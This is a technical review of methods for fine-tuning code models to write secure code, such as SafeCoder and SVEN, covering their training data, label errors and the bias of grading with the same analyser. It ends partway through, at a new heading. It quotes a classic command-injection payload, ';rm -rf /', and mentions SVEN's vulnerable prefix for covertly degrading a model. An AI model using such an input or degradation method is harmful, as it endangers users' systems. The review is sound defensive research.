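# Fine-tuning code models to write more secure code, and whether the gains carry over to other models

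## Why code models write insecure code and what fine-tuning tries to change

Code models are language models that write computer programs, either by continuing a file that a programmer has started or by answering a request in ordinary English. GitHub, the code-hosting company, released an early and popular assistant based on one, Copilot, in June 2021. The programs these assistants write often work but still contain security holes. One remedy is to train the model a little further on safe code, often paired with unsafe versions of the same code, so that it usually writes the safe version. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, SafeCoder, which later researchers often use as their baseline. In the paper's tests, SafeCoder raised the security rate, meaning the share of generated programs in which a checking tool finds no weakness,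 from between 59 and 70% to about 90%. That figure alone doesn't show what the improvement consists of or whether it would occur in other models.

### A user name in a shell command

Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt, Synthesize, Fine-Tune*, give a small example of the problem. CodeLlama-7B, a code model from Meta with seven billion parameters, had to continue a C program that takes a user name from the command line and looks up that user's details. The model wrote the line with `sprintf`, which pastes the name into a command. A call to `system` then runs the command:

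```c
char *username = argv[1];
char command[100] = {0};
sprintf(command, "id %s", username);
system(command);
```

With the name `alice`, the program runs `id alice`, as intended. But `system` passes the whole string to a shell, and a Unix shell treats a semicolon as a separator between commands. MITRE's *CWE-78*, a reference page on this mistake, gives `;rm -rf /` as an example of what an attacker could enter. The shell would then run the lookup, followed by a command to delete the entire file system. This matters a great deal when the name comes from a website or the program runs with administrator rights. It hardly matters when users run the program on their own laptops, since they could have typed the second command anyway.

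The programmer can fix this with a short change, replacing `system` with a function such as `execl` that takes the program and each of its arguments separately. No shell then interprets the user name, so a semicolon in it is just a character. The programmer can also keep `system` and escape the special characters first.

### Naming weaknesses and finding them

Security researchers sort such mistakes using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. The program above has CWE-78, OS command injection. CWE-89, SQL injection, is much the same mistake made with a database query. Version 5.0 of the catalogue contains 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). In this report, "weakness type" means one of these weaknesses.

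The types overlap, though. They form a tree that runs from abstract to specific, and a single line of code can fall under several of them. The example also contains a memory error unrelated to the shell, because a very long user name would overrun the 100-character buffer. Neighbouring types can also involve similar mistakes. A researcher who trains a model on CWE-78 and then tests it on CWE-89 has changed the type and the setting, but in both cases the programmer has let outside text act as a command.

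Reading thousands of generated programs by hand is slow, so researchers mostly rely on static analysers, which look for weaknesses in code without running it. The usual choice is GitHub's CodeQL. According to GitHub's *About CodeQL*, it turns source code into a database that records the program's syntax and how control and data flow through it, then runs queries against that database and links the results to places in the code. Many of the security queries trace data flow, which GitHub describes in *About data flow analysis*. The query for command injection looks for a path by which outside text, here `argv[1]`, reaches a call such as `system` without being escaped. GitHub's documentation for this query, *Uncontrolled data used in OS command*, uses nearly the same C program as an example. The corrected version passes the user name through an escaping function first, and GitHub considers the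 result safe if that function is correct.

### Likely code and safe code

A language model handles text as tokens: short strings such as a word, a bracket or a piece of a variable name. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole program x is therefore a product,

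$$P(x) = \prod_{t} P(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position t and $x_{<t}$ stands for everything before it. In the example, most of the security of the program hangs on one or two of these factors. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that after the opening lines the model gives 0.8 to a continuation that begins with `sprintf` and 0.2 to one that begins with `execl`. Four samples in five will then go down the `sprintf` road, and once that token is in place every later token depends on it.

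Code models are first pretrained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text and public code, and nothing in that objective measures whether the code is safe. If programmers on GitHub usually build shell commands by pasting strings together, that becomes the likely continuation. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about Copilot, which gives the completion that best matches the code before it, even though that may not be the best code by any other standard.

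Pearce and colleagues wrote 89 short, unfinished programs, each chosen so that a naive way of finishing it could introduce a particular weakness, and collected up to 25 suggestions from Copilot for each. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. The main part of the study used 54 of these scenarios, covering 18 weakness types from MITRE's list of the most dangerous ones. In that part, 44% of the programs were vulnerable, with a higher rate in C (50%) than in Python (38%). The researchers checked most of the programs with CodeQL and the rest by hand. They looked only for the weakness that each scenario targeted and did not check whether the programs worked correctly.

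The 40% figure, now the standard citation in this field, comes from testing a preview version of one product in August 2021 in situations the researchers chose because they were risky. Everyday code contains fewer such situations, so the figure is easy to misread. A later study by Majdinasab and colleagues, summarised in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026), put the share for Copilot at around 27%.

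Two scenarios in the Copilot study are better evidence of the cause than the headline number. In one, the user-name program, 19 of Copilot's 22 distinct completions were vulnerable. In a related scenario, where the prompt requested a *safe* call to the `ls` command, all 21 were. Pearce and colleagues took this as a sign that the open-source training code contained many vulnerable system calls. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the outputs because Copilot was a closed product.

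In one Python scenario, 11 of 22 programs had passwords or similar credentials written directly into the code. When the researchers added some lines that loaded database credentials from environment variables, which is good practice, the count fell to 1 of 22. They explained that good code tends to appear near other good code in the training data. So the model could already produce the safe version, and a few careful lines of context made it the likely one. Fine-tuning tries to make the safe version likely without those lines.

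Newer models still write insecure code. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 119 tasks, checking whether each program worked and then running an attack against it. On a single attempt, the newest flagship models wrote programs that worked but failed the attack test between 13% of the time (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 28% of the time (Gemini 3.1 Pro). These figures are not comparable with Copilot's 40%, because the tasks differ and only working programs can count as insecure here. This study shows the effect of habit too. When the task was to verify a signed login token, about 70% of the working programs in C and in Go accepted signing algorithms that they should have rejected, against 4% in Python. The Python library will not decode a token unless the programmer names the algorithm, so nearly every Python program named one.

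### From pretraining to fine-tuning

A pretrained model continues text, which is not quite the same as doing what a user requests. Developers therefore add instruction tuning: further training on pairs of an instruction i and a good answer o. In its common form this is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce the given answer token by token by lowering the loss

$$-\sum_{t} \log P(o_t \mid o_{<t}, i).$$

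The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to each token of the answer, so training on helpful answers makes the model more helpful. But the loss doesn't favour `execl` over `sprintf` unless someone selected the answers for security.

He et al. found that ordinary instruction tuning improves code security only a little. They sampled 100 programs in each of 60 risky scenarios from six open models of one to seven billion parameters, then checked the programs with CodeQL. Security rates ranged from 55.5% to 67.1% before instruction tuning and from 59.2% to 69.9% afterwards, with each model gaining roughly 3 to 10 points. SafeCoder adds pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs to the same training run and concentrates its loss on the tokens that differ between the two versions.

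Updating every weight of a model takes a lot of memory, and many groups use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with

$$W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where r is the small shared dimension of B and A and α is a scaling constant. Training changes only B and A. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096, which has 16.8 million entries, an r of 16 means about 131,000 trainable numbers, less than one per cent. He and colleagues used LoRA with r = 16 for their three seven-billion-parameter models, for want of GPU capacity, and trained all the weights of the three smaller ones. Any comparison of large and small models in their results is therefore also a comparison of two ways of training.

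### Why change the weights at all

The simplest alternative is to request secure code in the prompt. When He and colleagues tried this on four instruction-tuned models of the time, a general instruction to avoid vulnerabilities raised the security rate by only 2 to 5 percentage points. Naming and describing the exact weakness raised it by 3 to 8 points, but this requires the user to know in advance which mistake the model will make. *SecureForge* (2026) reports that frontier models told to write secure code still produced vulnerable code more than 13% of the time, even when given the static analyser's guidelines. However, system prompts that its pipeline had optimised automatically cut the rate of weaknesses by up to 48% without making the programs fail more tests. This approach needs no access to the weights, so it may well be the better option for users of closed models.

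Scanning the finished code is still worth doing, but Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, explains why it is not enough. The flaws that attackers pay for tend to appear only under rare combinations of conditions, and a large program has far too many possible executions for any tool to explore them all, so a scanner that finds nothing may not have reached the flaw. Livshits also cites experiments in which sending code back to the model for repair gave inconsistent results and sometimes introduced new problems. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of 149 papers, likewise found evidence that repeated refinement can add vulnerabilities, and concluded that security has to be part of training and evaluation from the start.

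Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it affects every program the model writes, even if the user doesn't mention security, and it leaves less for the scanner to catch. Anyone who has the weights can do this with modest resources. But it only makes secure code more likely. A model that writes the `execl` version 95% of the time will still write the vulnerable version in one program out of twenty. Livshits makes this objection to an earlier method of steering models toward secure code and prefers hard constraints on what the model may generate. Jingxuan He and colleagues concede that SafeCoder gives no formal guarantee.

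### Three readings of a gain

Suppose a model's security rate rises from 65% to 90% after such training. An optimistic explanation is that the model has learned to write securely, which in the running example would mean something like treating any text from outside as data. Such a model should also handle database queries and web pages securely, even in languages and on weakness types that its security training didn't cover.

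The same rise could come from memorised fixes. The training data contained programs that paste user input into shell commands, each beside a repaired version, and the model now produces the repair whenever that pattern appears. Memorised fixes are still useful because a few patterns account for many real vulnerabilities. But somebody has to collect examples of every weakness in every language, and any mistake missing from the collection stays as likely as before.

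The gain may also be partly an artefact of measurement. A program that never looks up the user contains no command injection, so a scanner will pass it. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026), an audit of several methods, found that 37 to 60% of the outputs counted as secure did not work, and that static analysers consistently overestimated security. SafeCoder is particularly exposed to this problem because He and colleagues used CodeQL both to select the training pairs they collected and to grade the results. Such training could teach a model to avoid the flaws CodeQL detects, which are not quite the same as the flaws an attacker can exploit.

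Each of these explanations can account for part of the same gain. Repeating the experiment on more models does not separate them, because He et al. trained all six of their models on the same security data, and all six could have memorised the same fixes. Better evidence comes from testing models on weakness types absent from the training data and checking that each program works correctly as well as passing the security test.

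## Building the training set of vulnerable and repaired code

Whether a weakness type is new to a model depends on its training set, and the training sets in this field are small and lopsided. SafeCoder and most of its successors use pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs, which a team can find in the history of real software or have a language model write. A more recent method needs no pairs and starts from ordinary programming exercises.

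### Mining GitHub

Programmers on GitHub save their work in commits, which are recorded changes, each with a short message about its purpose. A commit that removes a security hole is called a vulnerability-fixing commit, and the code before and after it forms a ready-made pair of vulnerable and repaired code. Such commits are hard to find. To collect them, He and colleagues started from more than 145 million commits of every kind in public projects.

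They first ran a quick filter that kept a commit only if its message contained a listed keyword for one of the weakness types. It also dropped commits that changed more than 40 lines or more than two files, since large changes usually do something other than fix a vulnerability. This left 150,000 commits. They then ran CodeQL on each project before and after the commit. CodeQL could analyse only about 25,000 of the commits, mostly because it could not resolve the libraries that the other projects depended on. A commit counted as a fix if CodeQL found a weakness of a given type before the change and none of that type afterwards. Of the analysed commits, 1,211 (4.9%) met this criterion, and the functions they changed became the pairs.

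Two weakness types dominated the result, so He and colleagues kept fewer examples of each. They also removed a few pairs on which CodeQL had probably erred, and added ten examples of null-pointer errors (CWE-476) because the mined ones were too similar. The final set has 465 pairs in 23 weakness types and six languages, or about three usable pairs per million commits.

The mined set has few examples of some vulnerability types. Cross-site scripting has 76 pairs and SQL injection has 67, but three types have only one or two. Command injection has 42 pairs, none of them in C, so the set contains no counterpart to the user-name program described earlier. Before training, He and colleagues duplicate the examples of rare combinations of type and language until each combination has 20 or 40. This evens out the training but adds no new fixes.

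Each pair also needs an instruction, so that it looks like a user's request followed by an answer. GPT-4 was given both versions and wrote an instruction that would fit either. One pair comes from a commit that lengthened an RSA encryption key from 1,024 bits, which is too short to be safe, to 2,048. Its instruction just requests a Python function that generates an RSA key. The prompt to GPT-4 set a limit of two sentences and included the line "My life depends on the instruction being short and undetailed". It also ruled out security-specific features. If the instructions requested secure code, the model might learn to write it only on request.

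He and colleagues then merged the 465 pairs with hand-checked pairs from SVEN, an earlier method by two of them. The merged set has 1,268 samples in 25 weakness types, so nearly two thirds of SafeCoder's security data came from SVEN rather than the automatic pipeline. But without the mined pairs, the security rate of StarCoder-1B, a small code model, fell from 92% to 74%. That of Phi-2, a general-purpose model from Microsoft, fell from 91% to 69%, about the same as with no security training. The results were poor on weakness types outside the nine in SVEN's data, so its 800 carefully checked pairs didn't make up for the lack of a few examples of the other types.

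### Wrong labels

Researchers who mine commits for training data assume that code is vulnerable before a fixing commit and secure after it. But the commit may also rename variables, tidy the formatting or add a feature, and a simple collection script will label every function the commit changed as vulnerable.

Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, checked how often functions labelled vulnerable are mislabelled. They drew 70 such functions from each of four datasets that researchers use to train vulnerability detectors, then read the code and the description of the fix to see whether the changed lines were related to the reported problem. The labels were right for 80% of the sample from Devign, whose creators had reviewed the commits by hand, but for only 54% from BigVul and 29% from D2A. In BigVul, nearly half of the errors came from linking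 a vulnerability report to the wrong commit. Most of the others involved unrelated edits or clean-up, such as adjusting a neighbouring parameter to suit the fix.

D2A's labels, like SafeCoder's, come from running a static analyser before and after bug-fixing commits and treating the warnings that disappear as vulnerabilities. Croft and colleagues found that most of D2A's commits were not security fixes and most of its warnings were false alarms, which raises doubts about SafeCoder's labels too. SafeCoder's are probably a good deal better, because more than 97% of D2A's warnings came from its analyser's least reliable class, and He and colleagues limited the size of SafeCoder's commits and removed some evident mistakes. Still, a warning can disappear for reasons unrelated to security.

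*VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) cites a later audit by Risse and colleagues, who examined 100 functions labeled vulnerable from each of three datasets and found real vulnerabilities in 39 from BigVul, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul. The Devign figure is far below the 80% that Croft and colleagues reported. Different criteria may explain part of the gap, since Croft and colleagues did not consider whether the code could be exploited and counted unclear cases as correct.

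Zhang and Chen tried to check the labels by running the code. For each of the 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul, an AI agent tried to rebuild the old software, construct an input that triggers the flaw, and run that input on the versions before and after the fix. This confirmed 57% of the labels and overturned 19%. The other 24% were unresolved, because failing to trigger a flaw does not prove that it isn't there. If the agent's verdicts are right, between 57% and 81% of the labels are correct. Two human reviewers agreed with at least 90% of a sample of these verdicts, but the verdicts agreed only modestly with independently made labels.

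The repaired version can be wrong too. *Beyond the Diff* (2026), which introduces the VulSpot dataset, tags repaired functions that a later security patch had to repair again. SafeCoder's CodeQL check covers one weakness type at a time, so a "secure" program may still contain a different weakness. Commits labeled as introducing a vulnerability can also be mislabeled. *VulContextBench* (2026) kept only 111 of 307 such candidates after an audit. The most common fault was that the label pointed to whichever commit had last edited the line.

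Most of this evidence comes from detectors, models that classify code as vulnerable or safe, where the damage is well documented. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) reports that tests on BigVul greatly overestimate detectors' abilities, compared with tests on the more carefully labelled PrimeVul. For models that write code, the harm has to be inferred. Since SafeCoder trains mainly on the tokens that differ, a pair that differs only in a renamed variable teaches the model to prefer the new name. The actual fix also gives the model little to learn from, since in VulSpot a fixed function differs from its vulnerable version by a median of two statements.

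### Files, functions, blocks or lines

Even with correct pairs, developers must decide how much of the surrounding code to train on. *An Exploratory Study on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation* (Li, Rabbi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group as *Prompt, Synthesize, Fine-Tune*, compared the options. It combined three public datasets, including BigVul, into 4,900 vulnerability-fixing commits in C and C++, and made four training sets from them: 14,622 whole files, 32,244 functions containing changed lines, 79,464 blocks (the nearest enclosing piece of code, such as the body of a loop) and 1.24 million single lines.

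They fine-tuned two models, CodeGen2-7B and CodeLlama-7B, on each set, with LoRA and with IA3, which trains even fewer parameters. Each model then completed 52 risky programs, half in C and half in C++, 30 times each, and CodeQL checked the completions that compiled. For the LoRA models, the table gives the share of compiling programs in which CodeQL found no weakness, with the number of such programs out of 780 attempts in brackets.

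| Training data | CodeGen2, C | CodeGen2, C++ | CodeLlama, C | CodeLlama, C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% (403) | 62.4% (390) | 60.4% (443) | 59.7% (384) |
| Files | 58.8% (416) | 62.4% (365) | 60.7% (410) | 61.4% (369) |
| Functions | 60.1% (418) | 64.2% (344) | 60.3% (381) | 65.1% (343) |
| Blocks | 62.4% (444) | 63.6% (349) | 60.7% (397) | 61.7% (356) |
| Lines | 59.1% (405) | 60.8% (341) | 56.3% (364) | 59.4% (318) |

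Training on whole files improved security very little. Li and colleagues conclude that functions and blocks work best, with gains of up to 6.4 percentage points in C and 5.4 in C++, because they leave out irrelevant code. Training on functions raised CodeLlama's security rate in C++ from 59.7% to 65.1%, but the number of secure programs it produced fell from 384 to 343. Less of its code compiled, mostly because it used undeclared names. In three of the table's four columns, every kind of training lowered the number of secure programs.

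Some of the damage may occur because a function cut out of its file refers to things declared elsewhere, although blocks lose even more context and did less harm. IA3 generally did less damage, and training on blocks with it raised CodeLlama's count in C++ from 384 to 421. Blocks therefore look like the best choice of the four, but the evidence is weak. Each percentage is based on 500 to 700 programs, so chance alone could produce differences of around five points.

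Li and colleagues also tried to find where one improvement came from. In a scenario where the model had to read an item from an array without running past its end, CodeGen2 fine-tuned with IA3 went from 16 secure completions to 19. They found 88 snippets with much the same bounds check in the training data. This fits the idea that the model repeats fixes it has seen, but a difference of three programs is weak evidence.

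More training data did not reliably help. For one family of memory errors (CWE-119), Li and colleagues trained on 100 commits, then 200, and so on up to 507. They highlight that CodeGen2's security rate with LoRA rose from 62.5% to 79.2% in C, but it fell from 81.2% to 62.5% in C++. Each figure is based on fewer than 90 programs.

SafeCoder gained far more from about 1,300 samples than these models did from 14,622 files. The tests and training losses differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the datasets alone, but label quality and the amount of unrelated code around each fix probably contributed to it.

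### Pairs written by a language model

A team can avoid messy real commits by having a language model write both the vulnerable and the secure version of each program. For *HexaCoder*, Hajipour, Schönherr and colleagues (2024) took 2,042 vulnerable Python and C/C++ programs that older models had generated for an earlier project of theirs. CodeQL had confirmed the intended weakness in each. They gave GPT-4 each program along with CodeQL's description of the problem, the line number and a hint about the usual fix, adapted largely from MITRE's catalogue. If CodeQL found nothing in GPT-4's version, they used it as the secure half of the pair. This worked for 1,776 programs, covering 11 weakness types.

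Much of GPT-4's success at repairing code came from the guidance in the prompt. In a trial on 30 programs from each of five types, its repairs passed CodeQL 43% of the time when the prompt only asked it to find and fix any vulnerabilities, 63% when the prompt included CodeQL's report, and 84% when it also included the hint. Command injection was the hardest type to repair, and its pass rate rose from 24% to 73%.

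One practical advantage of these pairs over mined ones is that they include the lines that load libraries. A common repair for cross-site scripting in Python is to import an escaping function and apply it to the user's input, and Hajipour and colleagues point out that most earlier training examples leave out the import. However, GPT-4's repairs, like human commits, can mix security fixes with other changes. In the paper's example, GPT-4 fixed a possible integer overflow by adding the necessary range check, but it also added a check that the program had read a number, and both checks are included in the "security" tokens.

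Secure-Instruct, the method in *Prompt, Synthesize, Fine-Tune*, uses models to write the vulnerable code as well as the repairs. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet MITRE's descriptions of 44 weakness types and had each model write ten vulnerable snippets for each of 78 combinations of weakness type and language, for a total of 1,560. For the 41 combinations that SonarQube covers, both SonarQube and CodeQL had to classify a snippet as vulnerable. CodeQL alone decided the other 37. Of the 1,560 snippets, 475 passed. The models then wrote five repairs for each, and the analysers accepted 856 repairs. Since several repairs can share one original, the 856 pairs contain at most 475 different vulnerable programs.

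Nineteen of the 44 weakness types were lost during this process. The models may have failed to write a real example or a working repair, or the analysers may have failed to detect the weakness. A detection failure would also affect Li and colleagues' other dataset, which has 15,600 secure snippets with no vulnerable counterparts and covers all 44 types. The analysers found nothing wrong with any of these snippets, but this is weak evidence that the code is free of a weakness that the analysers can't detect even in a program written to contain it.

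Synthetic examples also tend to resemble each other. Juliet, the one artificial dataset in the audit by Croft and colleagues, had no wrong labels, but 84% of its functions were near-copies of others. Li and colleagues suspect duplicates among their 15,600 snippets too. The approach remains popular. For example, *AlquistCoder* (Kobza, Černý and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic data to train a coding assistant with 3.8 billion parameters, and its data generator followed a written set of principles.

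### Ordinary exercises with a security angle

In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) start from coding problems instead of collecting vulnerable code. They took a 10% sample of KodCode-V1, a public collection of 487,000 synthetic problems, and had a language model list the weaknesses that a plausible solution to each might contain. They kept the 1,327 problems, all in Python, for which the model listed at least one weakness. For each of these, DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, reasoned about possible weaknesses and wrote a solution, and these outputs became the training examples. The whole process cost less than $100 for a model with 32 billion parameters, and about half of that went to the data.

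Wang and colleagues count 78 weakness types in the main text and 100 in the appendix, where they also name a different model as the filter. Both figures are several times SafeCoder's 25, but many of the problems would not worry a security team much. 71% are rated easy, and the most common type is uncontrolled recursion, in which a function keeps calling itself until memory runs out. The second most common, reading files from the wrong folder, is more serious for a web server.

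Wang and colleagues also do not check that DeepSeek's solutions are secure, though they mention discarding bad ones as a possible improvement. The missing check is less of a problem for them than it would have been for SafeCoder, because they want the model to learn the habit of looking for weaknesses and do not rely on a particular line being the fix.

### Choosing a source

| Dataset | Examples | Weakness types | Languages | Who or what judged the training data | What judged the trained model |
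|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCoder, mined part | 465 pairs | 23 | 6 | CodeQL | CodeQL |
| Li and colleagues, fixing commits | 14,622 files | no fixed list | C, C++ | Vulnerability reports | CodeQL |
| HexaCoder | 1,776 pairs | 11 | Python, C/C++ | CodeQL | CodeQL |
| Secure-Instruct, pairs | 856 pairs | 25 | 6 | CodeQL and SonarQube | CodeQL; separately, security tests |
| SecPI | 1,327 problems | 78 or 100 | Python | A language model | Security tests |

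Of these sources, only mined commits show mistakes that programmers made in code people used. They are also the most laborious to collect and the hardest to extend, because a rare weakness in an unpopular language may have no usable fix on GitHub. Generated pairs take a few thousand model calls and can target any weakness that has a description, but they are short textbook cases, averaging about 50 lines in Secure-Instruct. Filtered exercises take even fewer resources to produce and cover the most types of weakness, but they give the least assurance that each answer is secure. A team with a particular product to protect would probably do best to mix these sources, much as He and colleagues did with mined and hand-checked pairs, and to focus its manual effort on the weaknesses it cares about.

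### When one analyser selects and grades

The last two columns of the table matter more than dataset size. Where CodeQL appears in both, its mistakes introduce bias twice, in the same direction.

As an invented example, suppose 40 of every 100 programs from a model are vulnerable. CodeQL flags 25 of these and misses 15, and it also flags 5 programs that are fine. The measured security rate is 70%, while the true rate is 60%. Suppose we then train the model on pairs chosen by CodeQL until it no longer writes code that CodeQL flags. The measured rate becomes 100%, but the true rate is at most 85%, because no training pair dealt with the 15 missed programs. The true rate is lower if the model has learned to write some of the other 25 in a form that is still vulnerable but that CodeQL doesn't recognise. Five points of the measured gain come from dropping the harmless programs, which doesn't make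 the code more secure.

Most of the gain in this example is real. Using the same tool to select training examples and grade the model's code does no harm where the tool is right, and CodeQL is right often enough for researchers to keep using it. But they can't tell from the grade how often CodeQL is wrong.

HexaCoder has the most overlap between how its training data was built and how its model was tested. It uses CodeQL to confirm each weakness, locate it for GPT-4, check the repair and evaluate the final model. One of its two sets of security tests comes from the same earlier project as its vulnerable programs. Hajipour and colleagues removed programs that overlapped heavily with the test prompts, but the programs and tests are still not independent. SafeCoder has less overlap because people checked most of its merged data, but 42 of its 60 test scenarios are adapted from examples in CodeQL's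 own repository, the kind of code CodeQL is best at analysing. Adding a second analyser, as Secure-Instruct does, removes some false alarms from the training data but can't correct for weaknesses that both tools miss.

Evaluators can avoid this circularity by grading with a method that played no part in choosing the training data, preferably by running the programs and attacking them. When Li and colleagues did this with SafeCoder's version of CodeLlama, 17.4% of its programs passed the security tests, against 17.8% for the untuned model. In the original experiment, which was graded with CodeQL, the share of programs rated secure had risen from 57% to 91%. The tasks and some of the weakness types also differed, so the circularity can't account for the whole discrepancy.

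## The SafeCoder training method, step by step

In SafeCoder's mined pairs, the vulnerable program and its repair are nearly identical. The programs average 367 tokens, and only about 9% of those tokens are part of the change. If a model trained on both programs in full, most of what it learned would have nothing to do with security. SafeCoder therefore computes the security losses only on the tokens that differ. This idea comes from SVEN, an earlier method whose hand-checked pairs SafeCoder also reuses.

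### SVEN, the predecessor

He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, aimed to make a code model safer without changing its weights. When a language model computes the next token, it uses hidden states, lists of numbers it has computed for the earlier tokens. Their method, SVEN, puts a few extra hidden states, called the prefix, before the user's text. These states don't correspond to any words, and training adjusts only their numbers directly. The prefix affects the whole program because the model can use it when computing every later token. It adds only about 0.1% to the number of parameters.

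He and Vechev train two prefixes together, one for secure code and one for vulnerable code, and the user attaches one of them. They use the vulnerable prefix to test how far an attacker could degrade a model without anyone noticing.

Let c be the kind of code a training program x contains (secure or vulnerable) and ¬c the opposite kind. The mask m_t is 1 if token t lies in the changed part of the program and 0 otherwise. SVEN then has three losses:

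$$L_{LM} = -\sum_t m_t \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c)$$

$$L_{CT} = -\sum_t m_t \log \frac{P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c)}{P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) + P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \neg c)}$$

$$L_{KL} = \sum_t (1-m_t)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x_{<t}, c)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

L_LM is the usual language-modeling loss, computed only on the changed tokens. Lowering it makes the model more likely to generate the fixed code when given the secure prefix and the vulnerable code when given the vulnerable prefix.

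L_CT is a contrastive loss that compares the two prefixes. In one training pair, a Python function turns a user's text into a web page, and the fix wraps that text in an escaping function. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the escaping function has a probability of 0.6 under the secure prefix and 0.2 under the vulnerable one. The loss is then −log(0.6/(0.6 + 0.2)), or 0.29. If the probability under the vulnerable prefix drops to 0.05, the loss falls to 0.08, even though the model is no more likely to escape the text under the secure prefix. SVEN therefore needs L_LM as well.

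L_KL applies to the unchanged tokens and penalises the KL divergence between the original model and the model with a prefix. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. If the original model splits its probability 0.7 to 0.3 between two possible next tokens and the model with a prefix splits it 0.9 to 0.1, the divergence is about 0.12. The penalty keeps the model close to its old behaviour where the code doesn't affect security. The total loss is L_LM + w_CT·L_CT + w_KL·L_KL, where the two weights set the balance between the terms.

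The secure prefix raised the security rate of CodeGen-2.7B, an open code model, from 59.1% to 92.3%, and the vulnerable prefix lowered it to 36.8%. Adding the comment "The following code is secure" had no such effect. When He and Vechev fine-tuned the whole model with comments like that, it lost its ability to write working code and didn't become more secure.

Raising w_CT to as much as 4 improved security, but higher values made the model worse at writing working programs. Raising w_KL above 1.6 protected that ability but limited the security gain. At the chosen settings, CodeGen-2.7B solved 11.7% of the exercises in HumanEval, a standard set of small Python problems, on the first attempt, down from 14.0%.

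He and Vechev concede that staying close to the old probabilities is only an indirect proxy for writing code that works. Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) tested this proxy in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* by writing 91 security-relevant tasks with functional tests and running CodeGen-2.7B on them with and without SVEN. With SVEN, the security rate rose by 18 points to 72%, but the share of programs that passed the functional tests fell by 7 points. The secure-and-correct rate, the share of programs that pass both kinds of test, rose by only 3 points, to 29%.

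### SafeCoder's three losses

SafeCoder drops the prefixes and trains the model itself, during instruction tuning. On ordinary examples the loss, L_std, is the usual one for supervised fine-tuning. A security example has an instruction i, a repaired program and a vulnerable program. Python's `difflib` library compares the two programs token by token, which gives a mask for each, and the model trains on the sum of two masked losses:

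$$L_{sec} = -\sum_t m_t^{sec} \log P(o_t^{sec} \mid o_{<t}^{sec}, i)$$

$$L_{vul} = -\sum_t m_t^{vul} \log\big(1 - P(o_t^{vul} \mid o_{<t}^{vul}, i)\big)$$

L_sec raises the probability of the tokens that make up the fix, while L_vul, the unlikelihood loss, lowers the probability of the tokens that make up the vulnerability. L_vul replaces SVEN's contrastive loss, which compares the secure model with an insecure one. SVEN uses its vulnerable prefix to create the insecure model, but SafeCoder trains only one model and so has no insecure model for the comparison.

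*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the unlikelihood loss to stop language models from repeating themselves. The loss mostly penalised tokens that had already appeared in the text. Its form, −log(1 − P), has an advantage over reversing the sign of the usual loss. As the unwanted token's probability P approaches zero, this loss does too, so training stops lowering P once the token is rare. The reversed loss, log P, has no lower limit, so training could keep reducing it forever and distort the model.

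### The RSA example in numbers

The two programs in the RSA pair described earlier are identical up to `RSA.generate(bits=`, after which the repaired one has 2048 and the vulnerable one has 1024. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat the key size as a single token, though many models would split it into digits, and assume that the model initially gives 1024 a higher probability than 2048. The probabilities are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

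| | P(2048) | P(1024) | L_sec | L_vul | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.92 | 2.12 |
| After training | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

L_sec alone lowers the total probability of the other tokens, since any probability that 2048 gains must come from them. The effect of adding L_vul can be seen in the scores that the model gives each possible token before converting them into probabilities. Each loss pushes these scores up or down by an amount that can be calculated from its formula. Suppose the remaining 0.1 of the probability belongs to 512, an even weaker key.

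| Key size | Probability | Push from L_sec | Push from L_vul | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2048 | 0.3 | +0.70 | +0.45 | +1.15 |
| 1024 | 0.6 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −1.20 |
| 512 | 0.1 | −0.10 | +0.15 | +0.05 |

Adding L_vul doubles the push against 1024 and also strengthens the push towards 2048. But L_vul doesn't identify the right key size. It raises every alternative in proportion to its current probability, so at this point even the 512-bit key gets a small push upwards. Welleck and colleagues showed that, in general, when the two losses have equal weight, all the other tokens gain as long as the unwanted one has a probability above one half. Once 1024 falls below that, the combined push on 512 turns negative. L_vul is therefore a useful addition to L_sec but a poor substitute for it, because a model trained only on what to avoid might switch to its next most likely choice, which could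 be just as bad.

He and colleagues' detailed results for StarCoder-1B include three tests on weak encryption keys, the weakness type in this example. With SafeCoder instead of ordinary instruction tuning, the model's security rate rose from 83% to 100% in Python, fell from 54% to 24% in Go and stayed at 0% in Java. The mined data has three pairs of this type in Python, three in Go and one in Java. So the model did not learn a general rule that RSA keys need at least 2,048 bits, despite seeing examples in all three languages.

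### What happens without a mask

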